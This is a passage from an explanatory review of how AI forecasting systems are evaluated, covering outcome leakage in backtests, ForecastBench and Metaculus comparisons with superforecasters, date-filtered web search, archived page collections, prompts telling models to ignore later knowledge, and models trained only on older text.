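The researcher has to apply the rule to each question's deadline, whatever the outcome. A question about what will happen in Sudan before 2036 fails the rule in 2024, even though the answer is already known. This removes many long-range questions, especially for new models, because the outcome has to fall between the model's training cutoff and the test. Paleka and colleagues found that the time between the two is getting shorter.

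The rule does not fix questions written from the news. The Omira Street question passes because anyone could have checked either answer by mid-November 2024, but it is still flawed because someone wrote it after reading the answer.

Adding altered questions with the opposite answer partly fixes this. A researcher might change the street in a question so that the answer becomes no, and a forecaster then can't succeed by always saying yes. But the altered questions are still far too specific, and details can reveal which version is true. A recall of exactly 133,500 cases of apple juice sounds as though it came from an article, while a rounder number might not. A forecaster that sees both versions can also guess that one of them is true, which nobody could have known in advance.

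A better approach is to write the questions without using the outcome. For regular events such as company results and economic statistics, Wang and colleagues choose releases from calendars published before the forecast date. A fixed rule then sets the threshold from earlier data. The 0.6% in the British question, for example, was the first published growth figure for the previous quarter. A second AI agent checks that the question was still open on the forecast date. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some questions in their first release were written with the outcomes visible.

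### ForecastBench and the price in the prompt

Live tests avoid logical leakage because nobody knows the outcomes when the questions are chosen. ForecastBench, described by Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, releases a new set of questions every two weeks. It has two kinds:

- Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket.
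- Dataset questions apply a template to regularly updated data, asking for example whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Forecasters answer for up to eight dates, from 7 days to 10 years ahead.

AI teams receive the questions 24 hours before their forecasts are due. The original sets had 1,000 questions, half of them combinations of two others, while recent ones have 250 of each kind.

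Even a live test can favour early outcomes if its leaderboard counts only settled questions. In 2026, for example, a question about 2030 would count only if something had already settled it. Karger and colleagues' original design therefore also scores unsettled questions from prediction markets, by comparing each forecast with the previous day's market price. This keeps slow-to-settle questions in the score but rewards forecasters for agreeing with the market.

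ForecastBench's prompts also contain a market price, recorded ten days before the forecasts are due, which a model can simply copy. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how well copying would do on the Brier Index, which turns Brier scores into a scale where higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Always answering 50% gives a score of 50, and perfect forecasts give 100. The leaderboard also adjusts scores for question difficulty. The market-question scores in August 2026 were as follows.

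| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

The baseline models were close to guessing without the market price, and even with it they did worse than if they had copied it. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than copying the price would have. A stricter test by Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market and that none did demonstrably better, after correcting for the number of entries tested. That test used the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was harder to beat because it was ten days newer than the one in the prompt and slightly more accurate.

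A good independent forecast would often be close to the price, so a forecast that resembles the price isn't necessarily a copy. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations. Their 4.7-point lead over copying the prices therefore measures what they added better than their full score does. By the same measure, Cassi's system added 5.7 points.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that if an AI's forecasts are anchored to market prices, they will move whenever the market does, even when the market overreacts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is reasonable. Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring how much a system improves on the crowd, in which case it can safely be given the price.

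The alternative is to hide the market price from the AI agents. Wang and colleagues did this by blocking prediction-market sites, and the leading agents still matched the market on 54 questions, with the best three slightly ahead. This is better evidence of independent skill than matching the market on ForecastBench, but 54 questions is a small sample, and agents could still have found the odds in news articles.

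### Have AI forecasters caught up with people?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that Cassi's system led the AI entries and that it, like entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-values ranged from 0.14 to 0.41, so the data are compatible with equal accuracy but do not prove it.

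The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated the trend in scores and predicted that AI would catch up with superforecasters in June 2026 on dataset questions and in August 2026 on market questions. AI systems caught up on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's moved ahead on market questions at the end of June. This capability forecast was made before the results existed, so leakage can't explain why it was close.

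However, the human forecasts all date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered once. By August 2026, only 57 of their 90 market questions had been settled. The newest models have answered entirely different questions, so comparing them with the superforecasters depends on the adjustment for difficulty. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Metaculus compares people and AI on the same questions at the same time, and hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. Metaculus reports that in its spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the bots' 297 questions. Metaculus compared the combined forecast of the ten best bots with that of the professionals. A score of zero means a draw, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

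| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the most recent comparison, reports no statistically significant difference between AI and human forecasters (p = 0.935), though four professionals finished ahead of every bot. Together with ForecastBench, these results support the view in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) that AI has reached the level of top human forecasters on traditional questions, but they don't yet show that AI has a clear lead.

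FutureX covers a wider range of sources, but its score is less informative. It gathers questions from 195 websites, stores each AI agent's prediction several days before the outcome and later collects the answer from the web (*FutureX*, 2025). Chai, Liao and colleagues ran several agents on it for three weeks in September 2026 (*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, 2026). The open-weight model Kimi-K2.6 gave exactly the right answer 84.7% of the time, compared with 72.8% for GPT-5.5 and 39.1% for random answers. These scores count only correct answers, not probabilities, so an agent that is 51% sure gets as much credit as one that is 99% sure.

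### The cost of waiting

A new system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard after 50 days, although preliminary results on dataset questions usually arrive after about ten. Metaculus's spring tournament opened in January, and some of its questions did not resolve until May. ForecastBench's ten-year questions from 2024 will not resolve until 2034. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the resolved questions are mostly short-range, so the current standings provide little evidence about long-range forecasting.

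The delay also slows development. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) points out that a team that changes its system has to wait days or weeks to learn whether the change helped. Even then, a few outcomes are weak evidence of the quality of the reasoning. Chai and colleagues examined 150 forecasts on 30 live questions and found that forecasts with reasoning errors picked the correct outcome about as often as those without.

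Scores from different periods are also hard to compare. The superforecasters' market score on ForecastBench fell by 4.7 points in four months of 2026, although their forecasts had not changed. According to Dominus, the drop came from the way the Brier Index is calculated. The leaderboard takes a forecaster's squared error minus the market's, then adds the market's average error on all questions so far. For the superforecasters in August, this gave

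−0.0173 + 0.0769 = 0.0596, or a Brier Index of 75.6

The first number stayed the same, but the second rose as harder questions were added to the pool. A chart of the published index would therefore show the superforecasters getting worse.

### Simulated worlds

A computer game can supply new outcomes without the wait. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, use Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. The test works as follows:

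1. The game runs for 60 turns.
2. The forecaster receives a report with tables, maps and a history of events.
3. The forecaster answers questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240.
4. The benchmark scores the answers against the rest of the game, which the forecaster has not seen.

Each question has a fixed turn at which either answer can be checked, so the scoring date doesn't reveal the outcome. There are also no news reports to search or market prices to copy. The researchers can also change one fact in a saved game, such as adding 500 gold to a treasury, and play on to see what difference it makes. This can't be done with real events, which happen only once.

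The main test had 4,655 yes-or-no questions. Among nine selected models, average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would score. Errors generally grew as the questions looked further ahead, from an average of 0.205 at 30 turns to 0.264 at 210. The models made almost no mistakes on questions about the report itself, so their errors came from forecasting, not from misunderstanding the starting position.

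It is less clear whether skill at forecasting Freeciv carries over to real events. Across 30 models, the rank correlation with scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions was 0.43. The correlation with a general index of AI ability was slightly higher, at 0.48, so the game may measure general ability as much as forecasting. Lee and colleagues also warn that Freeciv has fixed rules and computer-controlled players that follow set strategies, whereas people adapt. All the questions come from 11 games, so many depend on the same few wars and collapses. The human comparison is even weaker, because ten people answered 24 questions and their combined forecast scored about the same as spreading the probability evenly would have.

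The game avoids leakage only while its later turns stay secret. If researchers publish the questions and outcomes, future models may train on them, but running new games is much faster than collecting new world events.

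## Web search restricted to past dates

An AI forecaster working on real events has to look for recent news itself, because its training data ended months earlier. When Wang and colleagues gave eight models search tools, all eight became more accurate, by an average of 3.4 points on the Brier Index. But in a backtest the events have already happened, so the same tools can find the outcome, just as coding agents found finished fixes online.

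FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* gives the example of New York's mayoral election in November 2025. If a model's training data end in July, they don't include Zohran Mamdani's win. But any serious forecaster would read his Wikipedia article, and the current version reports that he won. Researchers therefore usually restrict the search by date. For example, adding `before:2025-07-01` to a Google search should limit the results to pages from before July.

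### How later information gets past a date filter

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, describe four kinds of leak:

- Updated pages. One question from November 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The date filter let through a database of launches that dated from 2017 but included launches up to 2023.
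- Sidebars. The same search returned a 2016 article with nothing new in its main text. A list of related articles on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023.
- Wrong dates. A page that gave 2020 as its last update also reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Checking the date printed on the page would not have caught this.
- Revealing omissions. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran covered 1951 to 2025 and listed no war. That all but settled a question from October 2021 about whether there would be one by 2024. The page's own address contained "2025/06", and the filter still let it through.

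Paleka and colleagues add that comments and advertisements can bring current information into an old page. In another example, they searched for "Nihon Hidankyo", the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted the results to January–September 2024. One result was dated 14 January but highlighted the prize, which the Nobel committee didn't announce until October, so it certainly contained leaked information.

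### Rankings that reflect later events

A search restricted to pages from 2018 still ranks them with today's system, so pages about subjects that later became important may appear higher than they would have in 2018.

Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020. The first result was misdated and definitely leaked later information. The second explained how the Electoral College works. The researchers suspect that it ranked so high because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, but the reason may instead be that Congress normally counts the electoral votes on 6 January after a presidential election.

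A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous during the COVID-19 pandemic. That later fame may have raised the pages' ranking, but this is conjecture. The institute may already have ranked highly in 2018, and outsiders can't run the old search engine to check.

If the order of search results hints at later events, this kind of leak is hard to remove. The pages are old and contain no later facts, so a filter that checks their text finds nothing wrong.

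### An audit of Google and DuckDuckGo

El Lahib and colleagues measured how often date filters fail, using 393 settled questions from Metaculus tournaments. The audit had three steps:

1. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each question.
2. The researchers ran the queries with the date filter set to the day the question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question.
3. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b read each page, together with the question and its answer, and graded the leak from 0 to 4.

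A page gets 0 if it has no relevant later information, 1 if the information is on topic but doesn't help, 2 if it gives a weak hint, 3 if it gives strong evidence or answers part of the question, and 4 if it reveals the full answer.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with a page graded 2 or higher | 94.1% | 96.1% |
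| Questions with a page graded 3 or higher | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with a page graded 4 | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Leaks were more common for older questions, probably because the pages had more time to change. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. Choosing a recent as-of date therefore reduces leakage but still leaves far too much of it.

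Two people graded 134 of the pages to check the model. Its grades matched theirs on 76.1% of these pages, counting grades 0 and 1 as the same, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. Even rare errors matter, because a single page is enough for a question to count as leaking. If the model wrongly gave a 4 to one page in 200, about 39% of questions would have at least one such page.

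A second experiment makes it unlikely that most of the leaks were grading errors. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training cutoff. Each question had at least one page graded 4 in the Google search.

| Pages the model received | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Grade 0 only | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Grades 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 |
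| Grades 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Grade 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

With clean pages, the model did barely better than with no pages, and about as badly as always answering 50%. Fewer than five leaking pages cut its error by more than half. El Lahib and colleagues think the pages graded 3 helped because they confirmed what the other pages revealed.

The drop from 0.242 to 0.108 is probably larger than the effect on a typical backtest. The researchers chose questions for which a page revealed the answer, and they supplied the leaking pages without the dozens of clean ones that a real search would return. The grading model also knew the answers, so if it mistook a clean page for a leak, that page probably pointed to the right outcome. Selecting such pages would improve the forecasts even without any leak.

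### Why deleting the leaking pages doesn't restore the past

One fix is to have a language model read each search result and remove leaks before the forecaster sees it. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* tested such a filter on 61 past questions with five models. With the filter, the models' scores fell by 25 to 37 points out of 100. GPT-5.4, for example, dropped from 64 to 33.

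The filter removes a lot of leaked information, but some gets through. Wang and colleagues had a model review 3,087 pages for 100 questions, once quickly and once with more reasoning. Fourteen pages passed the quick review even though the slower one found information in them from after the cutoff date. Those pages are only 0.5% of the total, but they could affect as many as 14 of the 100 questions.

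Deleting a page also removes whatever it contained before the update. Suppose a newspaper reports in June that merger talks are close to collapse, then rewrites the article in August when the companies merge. The filter rightly deletes the August version, but this removes the June version too. A forecaster in June would have read that report and might have given the merger a low chance. Paleka and colleagues point out that a backtested model never sees such misleading evidence, so its forecasts can look more accurate than they would have been at the time. When the lost article would have helped, the forecasts can look less accurate instead.

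Figures disappear in the same way. The energy company Enron revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer give the original numbers that investors used.

A filter with access to the outcome, like the one in *Agentic Time Machine*, can introduce its own bias. Wang and colleagues report that their filter withheld an article that forecast award nominations two days before they were announced. A forecaster could legitimately have used that article. If a filter removes predictions that came true and keeps those that didn't, the remaining evidence is more misleading than what was actually on the web at the time.

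Backtest scores with this filter had a correlation of 0.92 with scores on live questions across 11 runs, but the runs came from only five systems, four of them built on GPT-5.4. The backtest scores could also all be too high or too low, because a high correlation shows only that systems that scored higher in one test tended to score higher in the other.

### Pages captured when the question is asked

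The most direct solution is to save the pages before anyone knows the outcome. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, does this for the benchmark introduced in *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025). When it writes a question, its agents search the web and typically store 10,000 to 20,000 pages. Most are news, but some are company filings, datasets or analysts' reports. FutureSearch says the first edition had about 150 questions and 1.5 million pages. The third has 2,386 questions.

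During the backtest, the AI forecaster has no internet access and uses a search tool called RetroSearch. FutureSearch describes how it works:

1. RetroSearch sends the query to a live search service that returns Google results.
2. It looks for each result in the stored collection and drops those it can't find.
3. A language model writes new summaries from the stored text, because Google's own summaries could contain later information.

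The forecaster reads old text, but Google's current ranking still determines the order of the results, so the "wuhan" problem remains, as the developers acknowledge. FutureSearch overstated the protection when it described the second edition's stored pages as "guaranteeing no leakage of the future".

The main difficulty is planning. Nobody can capture last year's web now, so each new period needs questions and pages collected in advance, and models with later training cutoffs need new sets. Running the test is also expensive. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) puts the cost at about $1 per forecast, or roughly $2,000 for one pass through the 1,907 questions the third edition had at the time. But FutureSearch can learn within hours whether a change to its system helped.

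Wildman and colleagues report that results from the stored pages are comparable to those from live forecasts. FutureSearch has a commercial interest in this claim, and its system leads its own benchmark with a Brier score of 0.116, against 0.120 for Claude Opus 5. Epoch AI also publishes results from the benchmark but takes them from FutureSearch's website, so they are not an independent check. Live tests run by others are better evidence. FutureSearch lists its agent as second of 284 entries in Metaculus's summer 2026 bot tournament. The company treats such tournaments as the final test, partly because a team can overfit a benchmark it uses every day.

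### News archives and keyword ranking

Researchers who use a general news archive don't have to plan for each question. Wang and colleagues used 20.1 million English pages that Common Crawl, a public web archive, captured between September 2025 and their as-of date of 1 July 2026. They sorted the pages by capture date, which is safer than publication date because a page saved in June can't contain an edit from August. For background, they added 684 Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia keeps every past version, so they could restore each article's last version from before July instead of deleting the article.

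The text in this archive can't leak outcomes, as the researchers say, but the choice of Wikipedia articles could still leak a little. The researchers chose articles on topics named in the questions and their sources, and they wrote some of the questions when they could already see the outcomes.

An archive also needs its own search tool, and a simple one is safest. Paleka and colleagues suggest TF-IDF, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives each word a weight:

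weight = occurrences in the document × log(all documents / documents containing the word)

The method has no learned associations, so it can't connect Wuhan with virology unless the words appear together. But the counts have to come from old documents, because later events can change the ranking. A name that appears in 100 of a million articles has a logarithm of 9.2. If the name becomes famous and appears in 100,000, the logarithm drops to 2.3. Wang and colleagues used BM25, a refinement of this method, and counted only documents from before the as-of date.

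Simple ranking can miss relevant articles, since a search for the exact words "jan 6" won't find an article that uses "6 January". Paleka and colleagues also suggest using an older embedding model, which matches texts by meaning but learned its associations before the as-of date. They warn that either choice may give much worse results.

In Wang and colleagues' test, the archive alone gave models about four fifths of the improvement they got from the archive and the live web together. It fell further short on questions about technology, health and culture, where it raised the Brier Index by 1.7 to 3.5 points, compared with 4.0 to 6.3 for both sources. Questions in these areas often depend on announcements by companies or regulators that a news archive may not include.

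*FutureSim* (2026) opens its news archive one day at a time. Agents work on 330 questions settled between January and March 2026 and can read only articles published up to the simulated day.

### Auditing the retrieved text

To use the live web as well, Wang and colleagues had a language model check each page without seeing the question or the answer. It withheld the page if it found information from after the search's cutoff date or couldn't establish the timing. In the runs that used only the live web, it withheld the page in 16.0% of 302,561 reviews. The project's reviews cost about $1,200 in total. Models scored at most 1.5 points higher with this filtered search than with the archive alone, so any remaining leaks had little effect.

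Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinForesight*, tested whether such an audit brings backtest scores closer to live ones. They had three models rank American shares by future return, predict how the market would react to events, and forecast company results. The models made these forecasts for one-week periods, some already settled and some still in the future. The backtests used three levels of control:

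| Control on the search | Average gap between backtest and live scores | Claude Sonnet 4.5's backtest score on market reactions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.120 | 0.823 |
| Dates and archived versions | 0.062 | 0.781 |
| The same, plus a language model that reads the text | 0.029 | 0.601 |

Claude's live score on market reactions was 0.593. Checking dates had removed little of its advantage in the backtest, but also checking the text removed nearly all of it. The text check did not help when Claude and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked shares, where the gap was slightly larger than with date control alone.

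A smaller gap between the backtest and live scores is encouraging, but a filter could also narrow the gap by removing useful pages that don't leak the outcome, since this would lower the backtest score. The live scores look surprisingly good. By the paper's formula, 0.593 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.10, and few people can predict share prices that well. If a fault in the questions or scoring raised both results, the backtest would match the live test even though neither measured skill.

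## Attempts to make a model forget what happened later

A backtest can fail even if it blocks every leaking web page, because the model may have learned the outcome in training. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a current model that names Argentina with near certainty when asked to predict the winner of the 2022 football World Cup.

One precaution is to ask only about events after the model's training cutoff, but this leaves few questions for the newest models, and the stated cutoff may be wrong.

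### Why a stated cutoff is not a guarantee

Developers publish cutoffs to tell users when a model's answers may be out of date. Paleka and colleagues point out that a cutoff does not guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. They tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has an official cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they then told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, even though the meeting was not announced until 8 November, after the official cutoff.

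This looks like knowledge from after the cutoff, but Paleka and colleagues say they can't confirm it. In October, the press was already discussing a possible visit by Xi in November, so the model could have guessed the most likely date.

Later information can also reach a model in other ways:

- The cutoff may cover only pretraining, the main stage of training. Developers then adjust the model using people's ratings of its answers, and these can contain a little newer information.
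- Developers add standing instructions, called a system prompt, to every conversation. The prompt for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.
- The real cutoff can differ between sources and topics, according to earlier research cited in *OracleProto*. A model may, for example, have newer news articles than encyclopedia pages.

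Researchers don't always agree on a model's cutoff either. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's cutoff as December 2024 in one table and January 2025 elsewhere. *OracleProto* uses 29 September 2025, the model's release date.

The release date is the safest choice because it is a strict upper limit on the model's knowledge, as long as the developer doesn't later change the weights or the system prompt. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. Developers now release models so soon after the cutoff that this may amount to using the release date.

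The drawback is that too few economic statistics have appeared since current models came out to judge their forecasts with confidence (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026, *Fake Date Tests*). A model released a year ago has only about four quarterly growth figures to predict.

### Telling the model to ignore later events

The cheapest way to use older questions is to add an instruction such as "use only information from before 1 January 2023". Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ExAnte*, tested this on three models from 2024. They gave each model a pretend date and set it several tasks, including these:

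- Predict a large technology company's share price one year later. A forecast counted as a leak if it missed the real price by less than 3% of the starting price. The researchers left out prices that the model couldn't recall when asked directly.
- Give the exact date of an unpredictable event, such as a disaster, that happened after the pretend date.
- List notable computer science papers published before the pretend date. The answer leaked if it included a later paper.

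The table shows how often the models leaked later information when the prompt gave only the pretend date, and when it also told them to use nothing from after that date.

| Model | Share prices | Events one week later | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.6% → 7.2% | 67.3% → 38.0% | 82.0% → 86.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.6% → 43.9% | 60.3% → 26.7% | 66.2% → 80.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2% → 5.9% | 97.4% → 97.7% | 78.4% → 77.3% |

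The instruction worked best on share prices, where some of the remaining "leaks" may be lucky guesses. But it also moved GPT-4o's forecasts much further from those of human analysts. The average difference was about $72 without the instruction and $491 with it. The model had mostly stopped giving the remembered price, but the forecasts it gave instead weren't sensible.

Asking a model to check its own answer for later information usually worked better. It reduced Gemini's leak rate on events one week later to 20.0%. However, no prompt brought the rate for papers below 38%.

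Using a larger model doesn't prevent leakage. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) reports that stronger models retain more information about later events and so leak it more fluently.

Li and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-5.1, about 200 Metaculus questions settled before every model's cutoff and about 275 settled after the last cutoff. The models had an average Brier score of 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. Telling the models to use no information from after 1 January 2023 closed only 48% of the gap. (One table labels 0.11 as the score with this instruction, but the paper's other figures fit only if it is the score without it.) The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but 33% on politics, perhaps because elections and wars get far more coverage.

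The later questions don't seem to have been much harder. Early forecasts by Metaculus users scored 0.232 on the first group and 0.243 on the second. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had probably trained on the answers, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204. DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions newer than both models, so greater skill can't explain its earlier lead.

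Some leaks were obvious. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' ratifications and answered 100%, despite the instruction. But an automated check found no later facts in more than 98% of the models' step-by-step explanations of their forecasts. The models still had an advantage on old questions, so remembered outcomes can evidently affect a forecast without appearing in the reasoning.

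Models trained to reason gave slightly cleaner explanations but had a larger remaining gap, 0.097 compared with 0.067 for the others. Li and colleagues suspect that this training teaches models to justify answers they have already memorized. A simpler possibility is that the reasoning models, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have memorized more than the smaller models in the comparison.

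### Changing the date in the question

Eliseev and Seleznev, who work at Russia's central bank, devised a test that doesn't require scoring forecasts. In one example, the prompt sets the date as 15 May 2005 and gives the US interest rate (3.0%), economic growth (3.6%) and inflation (3.5%). The model must forecast the interest rate a year later without using any other knowledge from after May 2002.

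The researchers then give the model a current date far beyond its release but keep the same statistics and 2002 limit. A model that follows the limit would use the same information in both cases, so its repeated forecasts should have the same distribution. None of the tested models, which included Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, passed this test.

In a second version of the test, the model is allowed to use everything it knows up to the date of the first forecast. It has read a lot about the economy of 2005 but nothing about the period after its release. This background can make a backtest look better than future forecasts will be, even if the model doesn't know the outcome. The models failed this version too, but a model that failed the original test may be using later knowledge here as well.

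Eliseev and Seleznev acknowledge that passing these tests would not prove that a backtest is free of leakage. Failing them is strong evidence of leakage but not quite proof, because an economist in 2002 might reasonably have expected interest rates to behave differently in 2005 and 2035.

### Hiding the company's name

Another approach is to remove details that a model could link to the outcome. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) used GPT-3.5 to classify news headlines as good or bad for a company's shares. They compared trading strategies based on the original headlines with strategies based on headlines where they had replaced the company's identity.

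Hiding the company's identity from GPT-3.5 raised the returns, even for the period covered by the training data. It should have lowered them if the model had been relying on remembered share prices. Glasserman and Lin conclude that the model's general knowledge of a company distracted it from the headline, especially for large companies, and that this lowered returns more than any leaked knowledge raised them.

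The experiment measures only the combined effect, so GPT-3.5 may still have had leaked knowledge. Removing a company's name also doesn't always conceal its identity, since a headline about a new iPhone is clearly about Apple. The method is even less practical for world events, because a forecaster can't estimate the chance of a ceasefire without knowing which countries are fighting.

### Checking the date of each claim

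Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, check the reasoning behind a forecast claim by claim. Their scoring method has three steps:

1. A language model splits the reasoning into separate factual claims.
2. The system finds the earliest date on which each claim was public, searching the web if necessary. A claim has leaked if that date is after the as-of date.
3. The system repeats the forecast with different subsets of the claims to estimate each claim's Shapley value, φ. This is the average change in the forecast's score from adding the claim, taken over every order in which the claims could be added.

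The leakage score is the share of this influence that comes from leaked claims:

leakage = Σ|φ| for leaked claims / Σ|φ| for all claims

One question was whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about buying out Tesla, with an as-of date of 1 September 2018. The model's reasoning contained seven claims. Three concerned a settlement that the model placed in late August but that came on 29 September, and a fourth gave the $20 million fine. These four claims accounted for 46% of the influence on the forecast.

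Zhang and colleagues also built a filter, TimeSPEC. It drafts a forecast using date-limited search, removes the leaked claims, searches for replacements and checks those too. It then makes a final forecast using only the question and the approved claims.

They tested it with Qwen3.5-35B on three kinds of prediction. In the table, higher performance scores are better, and the percentages in brackets are leakage scores.

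| Task | Instruction only | Date-limited search | TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking shares by return, December 2019 to June 2020 | 0.704 (26.0%) | 0.724 (73.3%) | 0.613 (12.2%) |
| Basketball players' salaries | 0.635 (58.5%) | 0.889 (61.7%) | 0.695 (12.8%) |
| US Supreme Court rulings | 0.815 (11.7%) | 0.835 (32.5%) | 0.818 (5.9%) |

Compared with date-limited search, TimeSPEC lowered performance by 0.111 on shares, 0.194 on salaries and 0.017 on court rulings. By these figures the largest loss was on salaries, although Zhang and colleagues say it was on shares. Removing later information had little effect on predictions of court rulings because old decisions and legal texts are good evidence about a coming ruling. It had more effect on salaries because a player's signed contract reveals the salary.

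On 1,942 older forecasting questions, TimeSPEC cut the same model's leakage score from 13.1% to 1.8%. Its accuracy, defined as 1 minus the Brier score, fell from 85.4% to 83.9%. Two other models lost less than half a point.

The share rankings show the limits of this approach. TimeSPEC scored 0.613, while a random ranking would score 0.5 on average, and nobody in December 2019 could have predicted how the coming pandemic would affect shares. Zhang and colleagues regard TimeSPEC's score as what an honest analyst could have achieved at the time. But the model may have picked the old facts that fit the outcome it remembered. Every claim would then have an acceptable date, even though the selection of claims depended on later knowledge.

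One of Zhang and colleagues' own examples makes hidden memory a serious concern. A simpler check, without web search, removed the most explicit claims about COVID-19 from a ranking of healthcare shares, but the new ranking still had a correlation of 0.95 with the real one. Some less obvious leaked claims had survived the check, so hidden memory may not be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues concede that TimeSPEC blocks leaked information but doesn't remove it from the model.

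### Models trained only on older text

A model can't remember an outcome if its training data stop before the event. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) introduced an early series of models built this way. In *DatedGPT* (2026), Yan, Tang and colleagues trained twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, sorting web pages by capture date.

Teaching such a model to follow instructions can reintroduce newer knowledge, because people or current models usually write the examples. Yan and colleagues had a current model turn old documents into questions and answers, using only words from the document and a fixed list of function words, such as pronouns and conjunctions. Current models also helped choose the documents, so hindsight could still have slightly influenced the selection.

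Yan and colleagues used the series to measure how much later knowledge helps. The models rated 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the share price. When a model with a cutoff in the previous year rated each headline, a trading strategy based on the ratings had a Sharpe ratio (a measure of return relative to risk) of 3.20. When the 2024 model rated all of them, the ratio was 3.65, so most of the performance remained without later knowledge. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) also concluded that the bias was modest in a similar test, because its dated model did about as well as leading ones.

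The main objection to dated models is that they are too weak to stand in for current ones. Each of Yan and colleagues' models has 1.3 billion parameters and took about 2,000 hours of processor time to train. The three whose scores the paper highlights got 23.1% to 23.7% on MMLU, compared with 25% for guessing and 86.4% for GPT-4. Eliseev and Seleznev note that dated models are several orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones. Larger dated models are possible, such as Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model mentioned by Ye and colleagues that was trained only on text up to 1930.

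The developers of dated models largely accept this objection. Yan and colleagues say they don't intend to replace leading models, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) offers its models as a conservative benchmark for measuring the bias. Dated models are useful for simple tasks such as rating headlines. But a weak model's failure to predict a war is little evidence of whether a current model could have predicted it from the same information.

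### Asking only about events after the model

*Hindcast* and *OracleProto* avoid retraining by matching the questions to existing models.

Ye and colleagues tested nine open models on 216 settled Polymarket questions that were newer than the models. They gave the models a tool to search an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments. The tool returned only posts written before each question's as-of date, usually a few weeks before the market closed. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models, with the best falling from 0.234 to 0.179. It helped on sport and awards but hurt on entertainment, where models mistook fans' excitement for evidence that a song would reach number one.

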